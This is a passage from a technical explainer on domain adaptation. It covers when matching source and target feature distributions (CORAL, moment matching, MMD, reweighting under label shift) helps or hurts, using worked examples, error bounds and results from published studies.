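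On the reviews, accuracy with K = 3, 4, 6 or 7 was within 0.5% of that with K = 5, while K = 1 and K = 2 did worse on many shifts. This suggests that matching the third moment helps, but it isn't evidence of an improvement over CORAL. K = 2 matches each feature's variance but not the covariances between features, which CORAL also matches.

Chen and colleagues compared their method directly with CORAL, using the same network for both. With the better moment order for each benchmark, their method scored 3.1 points higher on digits and 7.5 points higher on Office. Two later studies tested the same methods in their own setups. *Geometric Moment Alignment for Domain Adaptation via Siegel Embeddings* (Gharib, Hartmann and Klami, 2025) used Office and VisDA, a benchmark with computer-drawn objects as the source and video frames as the target. *ADATIME* (Ragab, Eldele and colleagues, 2022) used five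 datasets of sensor recordings, such as movements, sleep and machine vibrations.

| Test | Source-only | Deep CORAL | Higher-order moment matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, digits | 74.5% | 94.2% | 97.3% (order 3), 96.9% (order 4) |
| Chen and colleagues, Office | 75.0% | 78.0% | 83.7% (order 3), 85.5% (order 4) |
| Gharib and colleagues, Office | 71.2% | 73.6% | 76.8% (orders 1 to 3) |
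| Gharib and colleagues, VisDA | 34.5% | 70.0% | 70.5% (orders 1 to 3) |
| Ragab and colleagues, sensor data (F1 score) | – | 69.5 | 70.0 |

In the retests, the gain over covariance matching ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 points. Tuning may be one reason for the variation. Chen and colleagues chose their settings by grid search but, as Ragab and colleagues note, did not explain how they selected the best ones. The 70.0 in the last row comes from settings that Ragab and colleagues chose using only source labels. When they used target labels, which would not be available in practice, the average lead over Deep CORAL grew from 0.5 to 1.4 points.

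Matching an additional moment also increased error in some cases. Gharib and colleagues trained networks to remove noise from pictures of clothes. With higher-order moment matching, the error rose from 0.076 with two moments to 0.159 with three, the same as with no adaptation. But with central moment discrepancy, adding the third moment reduced the error slightly, from 0.074 to 0.071.

Their own method used only means and covariances and had the highest accuracy on both Office (78.9%) and VisDA (74.8%), so much of the gain that researchers attribute to higher moments may be available from matching the first two more carefully. The method combines each domain's mean and covariance into one matrix and measures the distance between the two matrices by the logarithms of the ratios between their variances. A variance that doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 counts as much as one that doubles from 100 to 200,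 whereas in CORAL's loss the second change counts a million times more. This distance is also zero when the means and covariances agree, so it would not detect the rotation either.

Matching with a universal kernel did not reliably beat matching covariances. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the 2015 kernel method scored 78.5% on Office, where CORAL scored 78.0%, and 81.5% on digits, where CORAL scored 94.2%.

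### The cost in samples

Higher moments are harder to estimate because a few extreme values dominate the average. In the example with a 45-degree rotation, 100 target readings give a feature's variance with a standard error of 0.13 and its fourth moment with a standard error of 0.74. The fourth moment is 2.67 in the target and 1.69 in the source, so its standard error is almost as large as the difference. With 1,000 readings, the standard error falls to 0.23 and the difference is clear.

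Kernel distances have the same problem. For this rotation, the squared maximum mean discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 is only 0.008. Two batches of 70 examples from the same distribution would give about 0.019 on average, because the estimate includes each example's perfect similarity to itself. The central moment discrepancy is also biased upward in small batches. *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) notes that the estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows, and suggests an unbiased version.

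Differences beyond means and covariances are harder to detect when there are many features. According to *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022), a test based on maximum mean discrepancy can detect only differences in the first two moments if the sample grows more slowly than p^1.5, where p is the number of features. This is a rate, not an exact threshold, but for 4,096 features p^1.5 is about 262,000, and the largest domain in Office has 2,817 images. With so few images, a universal kernel on these features would in practice compare little more than means and covariances.

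This is probably why accuracy does not keep rising with the order of the matched moments. For the shift from Amazon to webcam images, Chen and colleagues report 74.4% at order 1, 79.3% at order 2, 87.6% at order 3 and 89.8% at order 4, then 86.6% at order 5 and 80.2% at order 10. They attribute the drop to small samples, since each batch had 70 images per domain. Using fewer features reduces this problem. Gharib and colleagues varied the size of the matched layer on the same shift, and every method they tested, including Deep CORAL, was most accurate with 32 to 128 features.

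## Can a classifier fail when the whole input distribution matches?

Yes, because the same inputs can have different labels in the source and target, as with the rotations of 45 and 225 degrees. The theory that researchers usually cite to support matching includes a term for this problem, but measuring that term requires target labels.

### The bound that supports matching

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, set a limit on a classifier's target error. Let ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) be the shares of source and target examples that a classifier h gets wrong, where h comes from a fixed class, such as all linear classifiers. With unlimited data,

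ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d + λ*

A classifier's target error is at most its source error, plus ½d, a distance between the domains, plus λ*, the error of the best joint classifier. Any two classifiers in the class disagree at some rate in each domain, and ½d is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs. The term λ* is the lowest combined error, ε_S + ε_T, that any single classifier in the class achieves. It is unrelated to the λ in CORAL.

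To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ*. If h is wrong about a target example, then either h* is also wrong or h and h* disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus the rate at which they disagree in the target. That rate is at most ½d higher than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

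The bound appeals to designers of matching methods because they can reduce two of its terms without target labels. The source error needs only source labels, and the distance needs only inputs. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a simpler version of the distance by training a classifier to tell the domains apart. That version equals 2 × (1 − the sum of the classifier's error rates in the two domains), so it ranges from 0 to 2. Applying this formula to Fernando and colleagues' domain test gives a distance of about 1.92 before subspace alignment and 0.13 after. In *Joint Geometrical and Statistical Alignment for Visual Domain Adaptation*, Zhang, Li and Ogunbona (2017) cite the theory as a reason to minimise the source error and the distance together.

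The bound is more useful for deciding what to minimise than for estimating error. With limited data it has an extra term, which is already about 0.89 for linear classifiers on two features with 1,000 unlabelled examples per domain.

Ben-David and colleagues say that if λ* is large, training on the source cannot be expected to give a good target classifier. They consider a small λ* the most relevant case, as when a spam filter is adapted to a new user, because people mostly agree on what is spam. Assuming a small λ* is reasonable for the original inputs, but matching changes the inputs and can therefore change λ*.

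When the input distributions match perfectly, the distance term in the bound is zero, so the target error ε_T(h) is at most ε_S(h) + λ*. It is also at least λ* − ε_S(h), because λ* is by definition the lowest combined source and target error of any classifier. If the source error is zero, the target error is therefore exactly λ*.

In the half-power WiFi example, matching works because it lowers λ* as well as the distance between domains. Before the correction, no straight line classifies all eight readings correctly. The best line misclassifies one reading, which is a quarter of one domain's readings, so λ* is 0.25. Subtracting each domain's mean brings both the distance and λ* to zero.

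### Identical inputs with opposite labels

In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) construct a case in which matching the source and target distributions raises λ*, the lowest sum of source and target error that a single classifier can achieve, from 0 to 1.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Uniform on (−1, 0) | Uniform on (1, 2) |
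| Label is 1 when | x > −½ | x < 1½ |
| Map to z | z = x + 1 | z = x − 1 |
| Inputs after the map | Uniform on (0, 1) | Uniform on (0, 1) |
| Label is 1 when | z > ½ | z < ½ |

Before the map, a classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 1½ labels every example in both domains correctly, so λ* = 0. After the map, the input distributions are identical, so all their moments match and the MMD is zero with any kernel. But the source and target labels are opposite at every z. Any classifier is wrong at each z in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 1. A classifier with no source errors therefore gets every target example wrong.

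Subtracting each domain's mean, an ordinary correction, produces the same map, except that both domains are centred on 0 instead of ½. Without any correction, a threshold at −½ would label every target example 1 and be right on half of them, so the correction lowers target accuracy from 50% to 0%. The mirrored map z = 2 − x for the target would match the inputs equally well and give perfect accuracy, but only target labels or outside knowledge could justify choosing it.

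Zhao and colleagues then prove a bound that replaces λ* with a more direct measure of what went wrong:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d′ + min( E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| )

Here f_S(x) and f_T(x) are the probabilities that an input x has label 1 in the source and in the target, and d′ is a distance of the same kind as d. The last term is the average gap between f_S and f_T over source inputs or over target inputs, whichever average is smaller. Ben-David and colleagues' paper already has a bound with this term, but that bound uses a stricter distance that in general cannot be estimated from finite samples.

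Under covariate shift the labelling functions are the same in both domains, so the last term is zero. Low source error and matching inputs then guarantee low target error. This is the clearest theoretical case for matching, but the labelling functions must also agree on the features after the correction. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a single rule labels the original inputs correctly in both domains, so covariate shift holds before the map. After the map, the labelling functions disagree everywhere and the last term is 1.

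### Information that a projection discards

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) explains how the covariate shift assumption can hold for the inputs x but fail after they are transformed. If several inputs map to the same point z, then P(y|z) is the average of P(y|x) over those inputs, weighted by how common each one is in the domain. The weights differ between domains, so P(y|z) can differ even if P(y|x) does not. In Zhao and colleagues' example, z = 0.7 comes from x = −0.3, which occurs only in the source and has label 1, and from x = 1.7, which occurs only in the target and has label 0.

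This can happen even if a correction keeps every feature. The map in that example keeps all examples within a domain distinct and discards only which domain each example came from. CORAL has the same risk because it moves the source examples and leaves the target examples where they are.

Choosing a subspace adds a further risk, which Johansson and colleagues illustrate with two features between −1 and 1. The label is 1 when feature 2 is positive. The two features always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Each feature is uniformly distributed in both domains, so projecting onto either one gives a distance of zero between the domains. Either one also predicts the source labels perfectly. On the target, a classifier trained on the source is always right if it uses feature 2 and always wrong if it uses feature 1.

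Pan and colleagues' assumption for TCA holds here, because projecting onto feature 2 makes both the inputs and the labelling rule the same across domains. But the available data give no reason to choose feature 2 over feature 1. Keeping both features and matching covariances also fails. The correlation is −0.75 in the source and 0.75 in the target, and CORAL removes this difference exactly. The classifier trained on the recoloured source then predicts the label from whether feature 2 is larger than feature 1, which is right for half of the target examples.

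Johansson and colleagues also prove that fixing one projection for both domains never increases the distance and never decreases λ*, compared with letting classifiers use any of the available projections. So a method that minimises the source error and the distance does not necessarily minimise the bound, which also includes λ*.

Exact matching is also unnecessary under covariate shift if the classifier is flexible and the source has plenty of data wherever the target does. Johansson and colleagues illustrate how MMD can be misleading with two pairs of distributions. In one pair, the source covers the whole target. The other pair has a smaller MMD, even though much of its target lies where there are no source data.

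They tested this with a *domain-adversarial* network, which learns features from which a second network cannot distinguish the domains. The source was handwritten digits, and the target was the same kind of digits with some classes removed. The network's target error rose steadily as they removed more classes, and source-only training did better. When the target digits were printed over photographs, adaptation helped while few classes were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than source-only training.

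To find out whether the learned features had lost information, Johansson and colleagues kept them fixed and refitted the final classifier on target labels. The refitted classifier was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on target labels. In these tests, most of the error therefore came from target classes being mapped to the wrong parts of the feature space, not from lost information. Earlier results on digits over photographs, with all ten classes present, give some support to matching. Accuracy was above 55% with source-only training, above 80% with adaptation and above 95% with target labels, so features that work in both domains seem to exist for that task.

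One remedy is a *reconstruction loss*, which penalises features from which the original input cannot be recovered. Johansson and colleagues prove that the error from lost information is zero for an invertible transformation, and conjecture that it is smaller for nearly invertible ones. But an invertible transformation cannot make up for target inputs that lie outside the range of the source.

### How a lower MMD can mix the classes

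Matching can also make the classes harder to separate. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Rethink Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, show this for the squared distance between the source mean and the target mean of one class. With n_S source and n_T target examples in the class,

(mean gap)² = (1/n_S + 1/n_T) × (total scatter − within-domain scatter)

Total scatter is the sum of squared distances from the mean of all the examples, and within-domain scatter uses each domain's own mean. Suppose a class has source examples at 1 and 3 and target examples at 5 and 7. The domain means are 2 and 6, so the squared gap between them is 16. The total scatter is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20 and the within-domain scatter is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4. The factor in front is 1, so the difference, 20 − 4 = 16, equals the squared gap.

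A projection can therefore reduce the gap by bringing the domains together, which reduces the total scatter, or by spreading the class out within each domain. If the total scatter had to stay at 20, the within-domain scatter would have to rise from 4 to 20 to close the gap.

TCA and similar methods fix the total variance of all the data. That total is the variance within classes plus the variance between them, so wider classes bring the class means closer together. The direction that TCA chooses when everyone goes to the kitchen is an extreme case, because all the variance is within the rooms and none is between them.

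Wang and colleagues' formula shows that minimising MMD can spread out the classes, but not that it always does, as they imply, because some direction may bring the domains together without spreading the classes. To counter the spreading, they multiply the within-domain scatter by an adjustable weight, which can remove the incentive to spread the classes or turn it into a penalty. A second version rewards distance between the class means.

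On Office-Caltech10 with hand-crafted features, the two versions scored 55.2% and 56.2%, compared with 46.4% for joint distribution adaptation, which matches class by class without such penalties. Class separation may not explain the whole lead. Wang and colleagues also used a different classifier, which spreads labels between neighbouring examples, and they report results for the best weights they found, which in practice could not be chosen without target labels. With both kinds of penalty at a fixed small weight, accuracy was 53.0%.

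### Matching class by class with guessed labels

Zhang and colleagues keep features informative in a different way. They learn one projection for each domain, keep the two projections close together, and reward large variance in the target and well-separated classes in the source. They compared this method with TCA on synthetic data with three classes, two of which TCA mixed together.

They also match the classes one at a time, an idea they take from Long, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Transfer Feature Learning with Joint Distribution Adaptation*. Matching each class would address conditional shift directly, but it needs target labels, so *joint distribution adaptation* (JDA) guesses them:

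1. Train a classifier on the source and use it to label the target examples.
2. Find the projection that minimises the distance between the overall means of the domains, plus the distance between the means of each source class and the target examples that the classifier assigned to it. A constraint preserves variance, as in TCA.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected source data and relabel the target.
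4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

Zhang and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the guesses are usually good enough to help. The table shows average target accuracy.

| Test | No projection | TCA | JDA | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, hand-made features | 40.9% | 43.3% | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 55.3% | 53.8% | 63.5% | 74.3% |
| Human actions, depth video | 69.7% | 67.1% | 75.4% | 77.8% |

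JDA beat TCA by 3 to 10 points, but not on every shift. From Amazon to Caltech images, JDA scored 39.4% and TCA 42.4%. On the synthetic data, JDA could not separate the two classes that TCA had mixed. In the human action test, the researchers adapted to some people and tested on others, and repeating the label guesses made no obvious difference.

The method can go wrong because it checks its guessed labels using a distance calculated from those same labels. After the map in Zhao and colleagues' example, the source classifier mislabels every target example. The target examples it labels 1 have a mean of 0.75, the same as the source examples with label 1. The class-by-class distance is zero, so the loop stops at once without correcting any labels. With the true labels, the distance between the class means would have been 0.5.

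Guesses that are only partly wrong can get worse. In the rotation example, suppose a correction rotates the target data after each round of guessing until the means of the guessed classes point in the same direction as those of the source classes. With unlimited data, the errors change as follows.

| Rotation of the target | Error of the first guesses | Error when the loop settles |
|---|---|---|
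| 45° | 20% | 1.9% |
| 60° | 31% | 1.9% |
| 120° | 69% | 98% |
| 135° | 80% | 98% |

At 60 degrees, most of the examples in each guessed class belong to that class, so the class means lean towards their true positions. Each rotation improves the next guesses, and about a dozen rounds remove almost all of the error that the shift caused. At 120 degrees, most of the examples in each guessed class belong to the other class, so each class mean leans towards the other's true position and each rotation increases the error.

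Tommasi and colleagues used only the most confident guesses in their self-labelling test. This works well when the first classifier is mostly right, but it doesn't help at 120 degrees, because the examples furthest from the boundary are the most likely to have the wrong label.

### Linear causal models

Knowing how the data arise can show in advance whether matching will help. *Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (Chen and Bühlmann, 2020) studies models in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and the domains differ by constants added to some variables. The paper calls prediction *causal* when the features cause the label and *anticausal* when the label causes the features. Predicting a phone's position from its WiFi readings is anticausal because the position affects the readings. Diagnosing a disease from its symptoms is also anticausal.

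The method they examine, *domain invariant projection*, is closely related to TCA. In its simplest form, it fits a linear regression to the source data while requiring the average prediction to be the same in both domains. The table gives mean squared errors on the target in three invented examples.

| What happens | Source-only | Invariant projection | Best linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features cause the label, and the features shift | 0.200 | 16.333 | 0.200 |
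| Label causes the features, and the features shift | 2.600 | 0.086 | 0.040 |
| Label causes the features, and both shift | 0.200 | 4.066 | 0.040 |

In the causal example, the label is the sum of two features plus noise. The average of each feature drops from 1 to −1, so the average label drops from 2 to −2. The source-only regression predicts this drop correctly. The constraint keeps the average prediction at 2, which is 4 too high and adds 4² = 16 to the mean squared error.

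In the anticausal example without label shift, features 1 and 2 each equal the label plus noise, and feature 3 is only noise. All three features have 1 added in the source and 1 subtracted in the target. The source-only regression predicts 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.8, so its target predictions are 1.6 too low on average, which adds 2.56 to the squared error. Invariant projection predicts (2x₁ + 2x₂ − 4x₃)/7. Feature 3 has no information about the label, but it has the same shift as the other two features, so subtracting it cancels the shift.

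Chen and Bühlmann prove when this works in general. Let b hold the label's effect on each feature, s the shift between domains, and u the direction of s. Let σ² be the variance of the label and ρ its ratio to the noise variance, which is the same for every feature. The target errors are

source-only: σ²/(1 + ρ‖b‖²) + [ρ (b·s)/(1 + ρ‖b‖²)]²

invariant projection: σ²/(1 + ρ‖b‖² − ρ(b·u)²)

The paper's simplified formula for the source-only error omits the factor ρ², but its general theorem includes it. The source-only error grows with the square of the shift, while the error of invariant projection depends on the shift's direction, not its size. In the example, invariant projection has the lower error once the features shift by more than about 0.27, slightly less than the noise's standard deviation of 0.32. If the shift's direction is random and there are many features, the error of invariant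 projection is close to that of the best linear rule. This error is also the same in the source and the target, so source labels are enough to estimate it.

These guarantees assume that the label does not shift. In the last example, the label has 1 added in the source and 1 subtracted in the target. Feature 1 is the label plus noise, feature 2 is minus the label plus noise, and each feature also has 1 added in the source and 1 subtracted in the target. The two shifts cancel in feature 2, so its distribution is the same in both domains. Invariant projection therefore uses only feature 2 and misses the drop of 2 in the average label, which adds 4 to the error. Zhao and colleagues prove that when class proportions differ enough, any method that matches the distributions perfectly must have some error.

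Matching more flexible features can fail even without label shift. Chen and Bühlmann repeat the successful example but match the averages of the features' absolute values. The error is 0.044 on the source and 0.667 on the target. Features 1 and 2 are centred on 1 in the source and on −1 in the target, so their absolute values have similar distributions, but those absolute values rise with the label in the source and fall with it in the target.

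If both the features and the label can shift freely and there is only one source, several explanations can fit the target inputs, as in the clinic example. For instance, if x = 2y + noise + a and x averages 3 in the target, the shift a could be 0 with an average label of 1.5, or 3 with an average label of 0.

### Features that stay the same within each class

Labelled data from several source domains can help rule out some of these explanations. Researchers can look for *conditionally invariant components*, which are features whose distribution within each class is the same in every domain. They can compare these distributions across the source domains without guessing any labels.

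Chen and Bühlmann combine invariant features with matching. Their method first predicts the label from the invariant features, then uses this prediction to remove the effect of label shift from the other features, and matches what remains. Label shift still adds error, but with the values from the successful example, it would add about 5.4 times less than with invariant projection alone. The guarantee requires that there are at least two source domains and that any shift of the target features is a combination of shifts between the sources. The guarantee may not hold if the target changes in a new way, such as through a new type of scanner.

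Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, use invariant features to detect a failed match. They call a feature *label-flipping* if its correlation with a class has opposite signs in the source and the target, like feature 1 in Johansson and colleagues' example. A classifier that uses only invariant features has the same error rate within each class in both domains, so source labels give an approximate estimate of its target error. If it is wrong on about 10% of target examples and disagrees with a matched classifier on 60% of them, the matched classifier must be wrong on at least about 50%.

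Classifiers that use only invariant features are often not the most accurate, because they ignore other features that would help on the target. Wu and colleagues' method, JointDIP, matches these other features jointly with the invariant ones. If Johansson and colleagues' example had a third feature that followed the label in both domains, feature 1 alone would still have the same distribution in both. Its joint distribution with the third feature would differ, however, because feature 1 is negative for label 1 in the source and positive for label 1 in the target. Joint matching would therefore favour feature 2. Wu and colleagues prove for linear causal models that joint matching makes label-flipping less likely. The method still needs source domains that differ enough to reveal which features are invariant.

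## What happens when class proportions change?

Changing the class proportions shifts the mean and covariance of the data even if the distribution within each class stays the same. CORAL, subspace alignment and transfer component analysis compare whole domains, so they treat this shift as a difference to remove.

### Class proportions inside the covariance matrix

Suppose two classes have the same within-class covariance matrix W, their means differ by Δ, and a share p of the examples is positive. On average, a positive example then lies (1 − p)Δ from the overall mean, and a negative one lies −pΔ from it. The class means therefore contribute

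p(1 − p)²ΔΔᵀ + (1 − p)p²ΔΔᵀ = p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ

to the covariance, where ΔΔᵀ is the table of products of the entries of Δ. The total is

C = W + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ

The four office and kitchen readings fit this formula. Each room has the covariance matrix [1 2; 2 4], and the room means differ by 4 for access point A and by 2 for B. With half of the readings from each room, the total is

[1 2; 2 4] + 0.25 × [16 8; 8 4] = [5 4; 4 5]

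If 90% of the readings come from the office, the factor p(1 − p) drops from 0.25 to 0.09 and the covariance matrix becomes [2.44 2.72; 2.72 4.36]. The variance of A roughly halves and its mean rises by 1.6 dB, even though the access points have not changed.

CORAL can't separate the two parts of C because it uses the covariance of each whole domain and no class labels. Sun and colleagues suggest it for targets that change rapidly, such as the scenes in a long video stream, because recalculating it takes little computation. But the mix of objects also changes from scene to scene, so CORAL would probably be correcting partly for the change in mix.

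### A threshold in the wrong place

Suppose one feature separates two classes, centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Half of the source examples are positive, compared with 90% of the target examples. The source then has mean 0 and variance 0.25 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.25. The target has mean 0.8 and variance 0.25 + 0.09 × 4 = 0.61.

The best source threshold is 0. It misclassifies the 2.3% of examples in each class whose noise exceeds two standard deviations toward the other class. Changing the class proportions doesn't affect that rate, so the target error is also 2.3% without any correction.

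Standardising each domain aligns the target's mean with the source's, which moves the threshold to 0.8 on the target's original scale. That is 0.4 standard deviations below the centre of the positive class, so 34.5% of positive examples are misclassified. The target error is 0.9 × 34.5%, or about 31%, compared with 10% for labelling every example positive.

The best adjustment is in the opposite direction. When most examples are positive, an ambiguous example is probably positive too, so the best threshold is −0.27, which gives an error of 1.2%.

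| Positive share of the target | Error with no correction | Error after standardising | Error with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 60% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| 80% | 2.3% | 17% | 1.7% |
| 90% | 2.3% | 31% | 1.2% |
| 100% | 2.3% | 50% | 0% |

Standardising adds little error when class proportions change slightly. If the target is 60% positive, it adds 1.3 points, which is reasonable where sensors often drift. The added error rises steeply with larger changes. A session of brain recordings with far more examples of one class than another would have the same problem.

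Most of this damage comes from matching the means. If we match only the variances in the example, the threshold stays at 0 and the error stays at 2.3%. With more features, matching covariances can also tilt the boundary between the classes, but the effect may be slight. For example, suppose two features have noise variances of 1 and 0.25, and the class means differ by 2 on both. If we match the covariances of a 50% positive source and a 90% positive target, and keep the boundary midway between the classes, the error rises only from 1.27% to 1.29%.

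### How much error a perfect match forces

Matching the whole distribution, not only the mean and variance, makes the problem worse. Let q be the share of examples that a classifier calls positive. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, q is the same in both. Each error changes the number of positive calls by one, so q can differ from the true positive share by at most the error rate. This holds in the source, where the share is p_S, and in the target, where it is p_T. Therefore

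ε_S + ε_T ≥ |p_S − p_T|

In the example this is 0.4, so if the two distributions matched perfectly, a classifier with no source errors would get at least 40% of the target wrong. Standardising does a little better because it leaves the shapes of the distributions different. The classifier then labels 59% of the target positive, compared with 50% of the source.

Zhao and colleagues prove a more general-looking bound:

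ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

Here d_Y is the distance between the two domains' class proportions, and d_Z is the distance between their feature distributions. The bound applies when d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, the square root of a divergence that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For class proportions, the divergence is the entropy of the average proportions minus the average of the two entropies, which in the example is 0.881 − (1 + 0.469)/2 = 0.147. With perfect alignment d_Z is 0, so the bound is half this divergence, about 0.07.

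That is less than a fifth of 0.4, and the ratio is even smaller for smaller changes in class proportions. If the target is 60% positive, Zhao and colleagues' bound is 0.004 and the simple one is 0.1.

The looseness comes from one step of the proof. The distance between the source labels and the target labels is at most the sum of the distances from source labels to source predictions, from source predictions to target predictions, and from target predictions to target labels. The middle distance is at most d_Z, because the predictions depend only on the features. The other two are at most √ε_S and √ε_T. The square root of a small error rate is much larger than the rate itself (√0.05 ≈ 0.22), so a small error seems to allow a large difference in proportions.

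Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not necessarily the tightest. In their example with opposite labels, the class proportions are equal, so their bound is 0 even though the two error rates add up to 1. The simple bound is also 0, because both bounds measure only class proportions.

Both bounds still hold if each domain has its own transformation. Transforming only the source, as CORAL does, is therefore no way around them.

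### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect by training a domain-adversarial network on four source and target pairs from three digit datasets, MNIST, USPS and SVHN. MNIST and USPS contain handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. The ten digits occur in different proportions in each dataset.

Target accuracy rose rapidly for fewer than 10 iterations and then slowly declined, while source training accuracy kept increasing. Two further tests made the class proportions more uneven. One removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, with USPS as the target. The other used only zeros and ones and removed 70% of the source zeros. Averaged over five runs, the decline was stronger in both tests.

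The bound would predict this pattern if longer training brings the features closer to a perfect match. The first four pairs alone would be weak evidence, since adversarial training can deteriorate for other reasons. The stronger decline with more uneven classes is more convincing. In practice, nobody can see the peak without target labels, and source accuracy does not reveal the decline.

### Reweighting the source before matching

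Tachet des Combes and colleagues propose changing what the method matches. They assume *generalised label shift*, meaning that some features have the same distribution within each class in both domains. Ordinary label shift requires this of the raw inputs, which is unrealistic when the source is drawings and the target is photographs. A perfect classifier's outputs satisfy the generalised version whatever the class proportions, but their overall distributions match only if the proportions are the same in both domains.

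If the assumption holds, the target's features are distributed like the source's after giving each source example of class y the weight

w_y = (target share of class y) / (source share of class y)

So the method should match the target with the weighted source. In the threshold example, positive source examples get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and negative ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted source then has mean 0.8 and variance 0.61, the same as the target, so a matching method has no difference in mean or variance left to remove. Training on the weighted source also moves the threshold to −0.27. The same weights would work for CORAL if they were used to calculate the source's mean and covariance.

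The target shares are unknown, but it is possible to estimate them from the source classifier's mistakes. Tachet des Combes and colleagues adapt a method by Lipton and colleagues, which uses the *confusion matrix* C, the table of how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class in the source. If μ lists how often it predicts each class in the target, then

w = C⁻¹μ

The classifier in the example labels 97.7% of positive examples and 2.3% of negative examples as positive. It labels 88.2% of the target examples as positive. If the positive share of the target is π, then 0.882 = 0.977π + 0.023(1 − π), which gives π = 0.9. Inverting C can be unstable with limited data, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead look for the non-negative weights that come closest to satisfying the equation. They update the weights after every pass through the training data.

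The estimate of π is fairly precise if the classifier is good. With 100 target examples, its standard error is 3.4 percentage points. A classifier that misclassifies 40% of each class would give a standard error of 25 points, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

The method also depends on the classifier having the same error rates on each class in both domains. If the target is still half positive but sensor drift has raised every reading by 0.8, the classifier labels 67% of the target positive, and the formula gives a positive share of 68%. Lowering the threshold to suit that estimate raises the error from 17% to 21%, whereas standardising would reduce it to 2.3%. The target mean is 0.8, as it was when the class proportions changed, but the variance is 1.25 instead of 0.61. Someone who knows that the spread within each class is stable could therefore tell drift from a change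 in proportions.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that if generalised label shift holds, the sum of the source and target errors is at most twice the classifier's highest per-class error rate in the source. But matching the weighted distributions does not guarantee that generalised label shift holds. In Zhao and colleagues' example with opposite labels, the class proportions are the same in both domains, so the correct weights are all 1 and the distributions match, but a classifier with no source errors still gets every target label wrong. Matching is enough if each class occupies its own region of the feature space and that region is the same in both domains. Tachet des Combes and colleagues also show that the weights stop changing once the source error is zero and the weighted distributions match, even if the weights are wrong.

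### How much reweighting recovers

To test this, Tachet des Combes and colleagues removed 70% of the source examples in half of the classes. Office-Home has about 15,000 pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles, from clip art to photographs. The table shows target accuracies, and the matching method is a domain-adversarial network.

| Test with uneven source classes | Source-only | Matching | Matching with estimated weights | Matching with true weights |
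|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

With the original class proportions, matching scored 93.2% on digits and 61.9% on VisDA. Making the classes uneven lowered the scores by 10 points on digits and 9 on VisDA, and the estimated weights recovered about 9 and 7 of those points. Weights also improved a network that matches distributions by maximum mean discrepancy, by 6.5 points on VisDA and 2 on Office-Home.

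On digits, almost all of the gain came from reweighting the matching term. Using the true weights in that term raised accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while reweighting only the classification loss raised it to 84.5%. Errors came from matching domains with different class proportions, which pushed classes that are common in the target onto classes that are rare in it.

With more than two classes, the simple bound becomes half the sum of the absolute differences in class proportions. If the digits were otherwise equally common, removing 70% of the examples of half the digits would give a bound of about 27%. The matched network's error was only 17%, so the match was probably incomplete, which led to fewer errors.

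These scores are optimistic for practical use, because each is the best target accuracy at any point in training, and choosing that point requires target labels. Using the best score also favours plain matching, whose accuracy falls later, so the benefit of weights could be larger at the end of training.

Another test used 100 tasks made from random subsets of the classes in MNIST and USPS. Using estimated weights improved the adversarial network on all 100, by 6.6 points on average, compared with 8.1 using true weights. The gains grew with the difference in class proportions.

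### Matching within classes

*When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (Luo and Ren, 2024) proves that when class proportions differ between source and target, no transformation can match both the whole feature distribution and the distribution within each class, unless it destroys information about the classes. Suppose there are two classes, and the positive class makes up 50% of the source and 90% of the target. If a transformation matches each class, the source features are distributed as 0.5P₊ + 0.5P₋ and the target features as 0.9P₊ + 0.1P₋, where P₊ and P₋ are the distributions within each class. These are equal only if P₊ = P₋, and then the features cannot separate the classes.

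They also prove that transforming the inputs alone can't make the joint distribution of features and labels the same in both domains, because it doesn't change the label proportions. So the classifier can have the wrong threshold even when the features match perfectly within each class. This doesn't matter if the classes don't overlap, because one classifier can then label every example correctly in both domains. In the threshold example, the classes overlap slightly, and the source threshold has an error of 2.3% when 1.2% is possible.

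Luo and Ren's method estimates weights from the confusion matrix and matches each class separately, using guessed labels for the target. They kept between 10% and 90% of the source examples in half of the classes and compared the method with versions that omit either the weights or the class-by-class matching. The dataset is VisDA according to the text but Office-Home according to the table's caption.

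| Correction | Accuracy, 10% kept | Accuracy, 90% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 56.8% | 57.8% |
| Matching whole domains | 55.3% | 58.6% |
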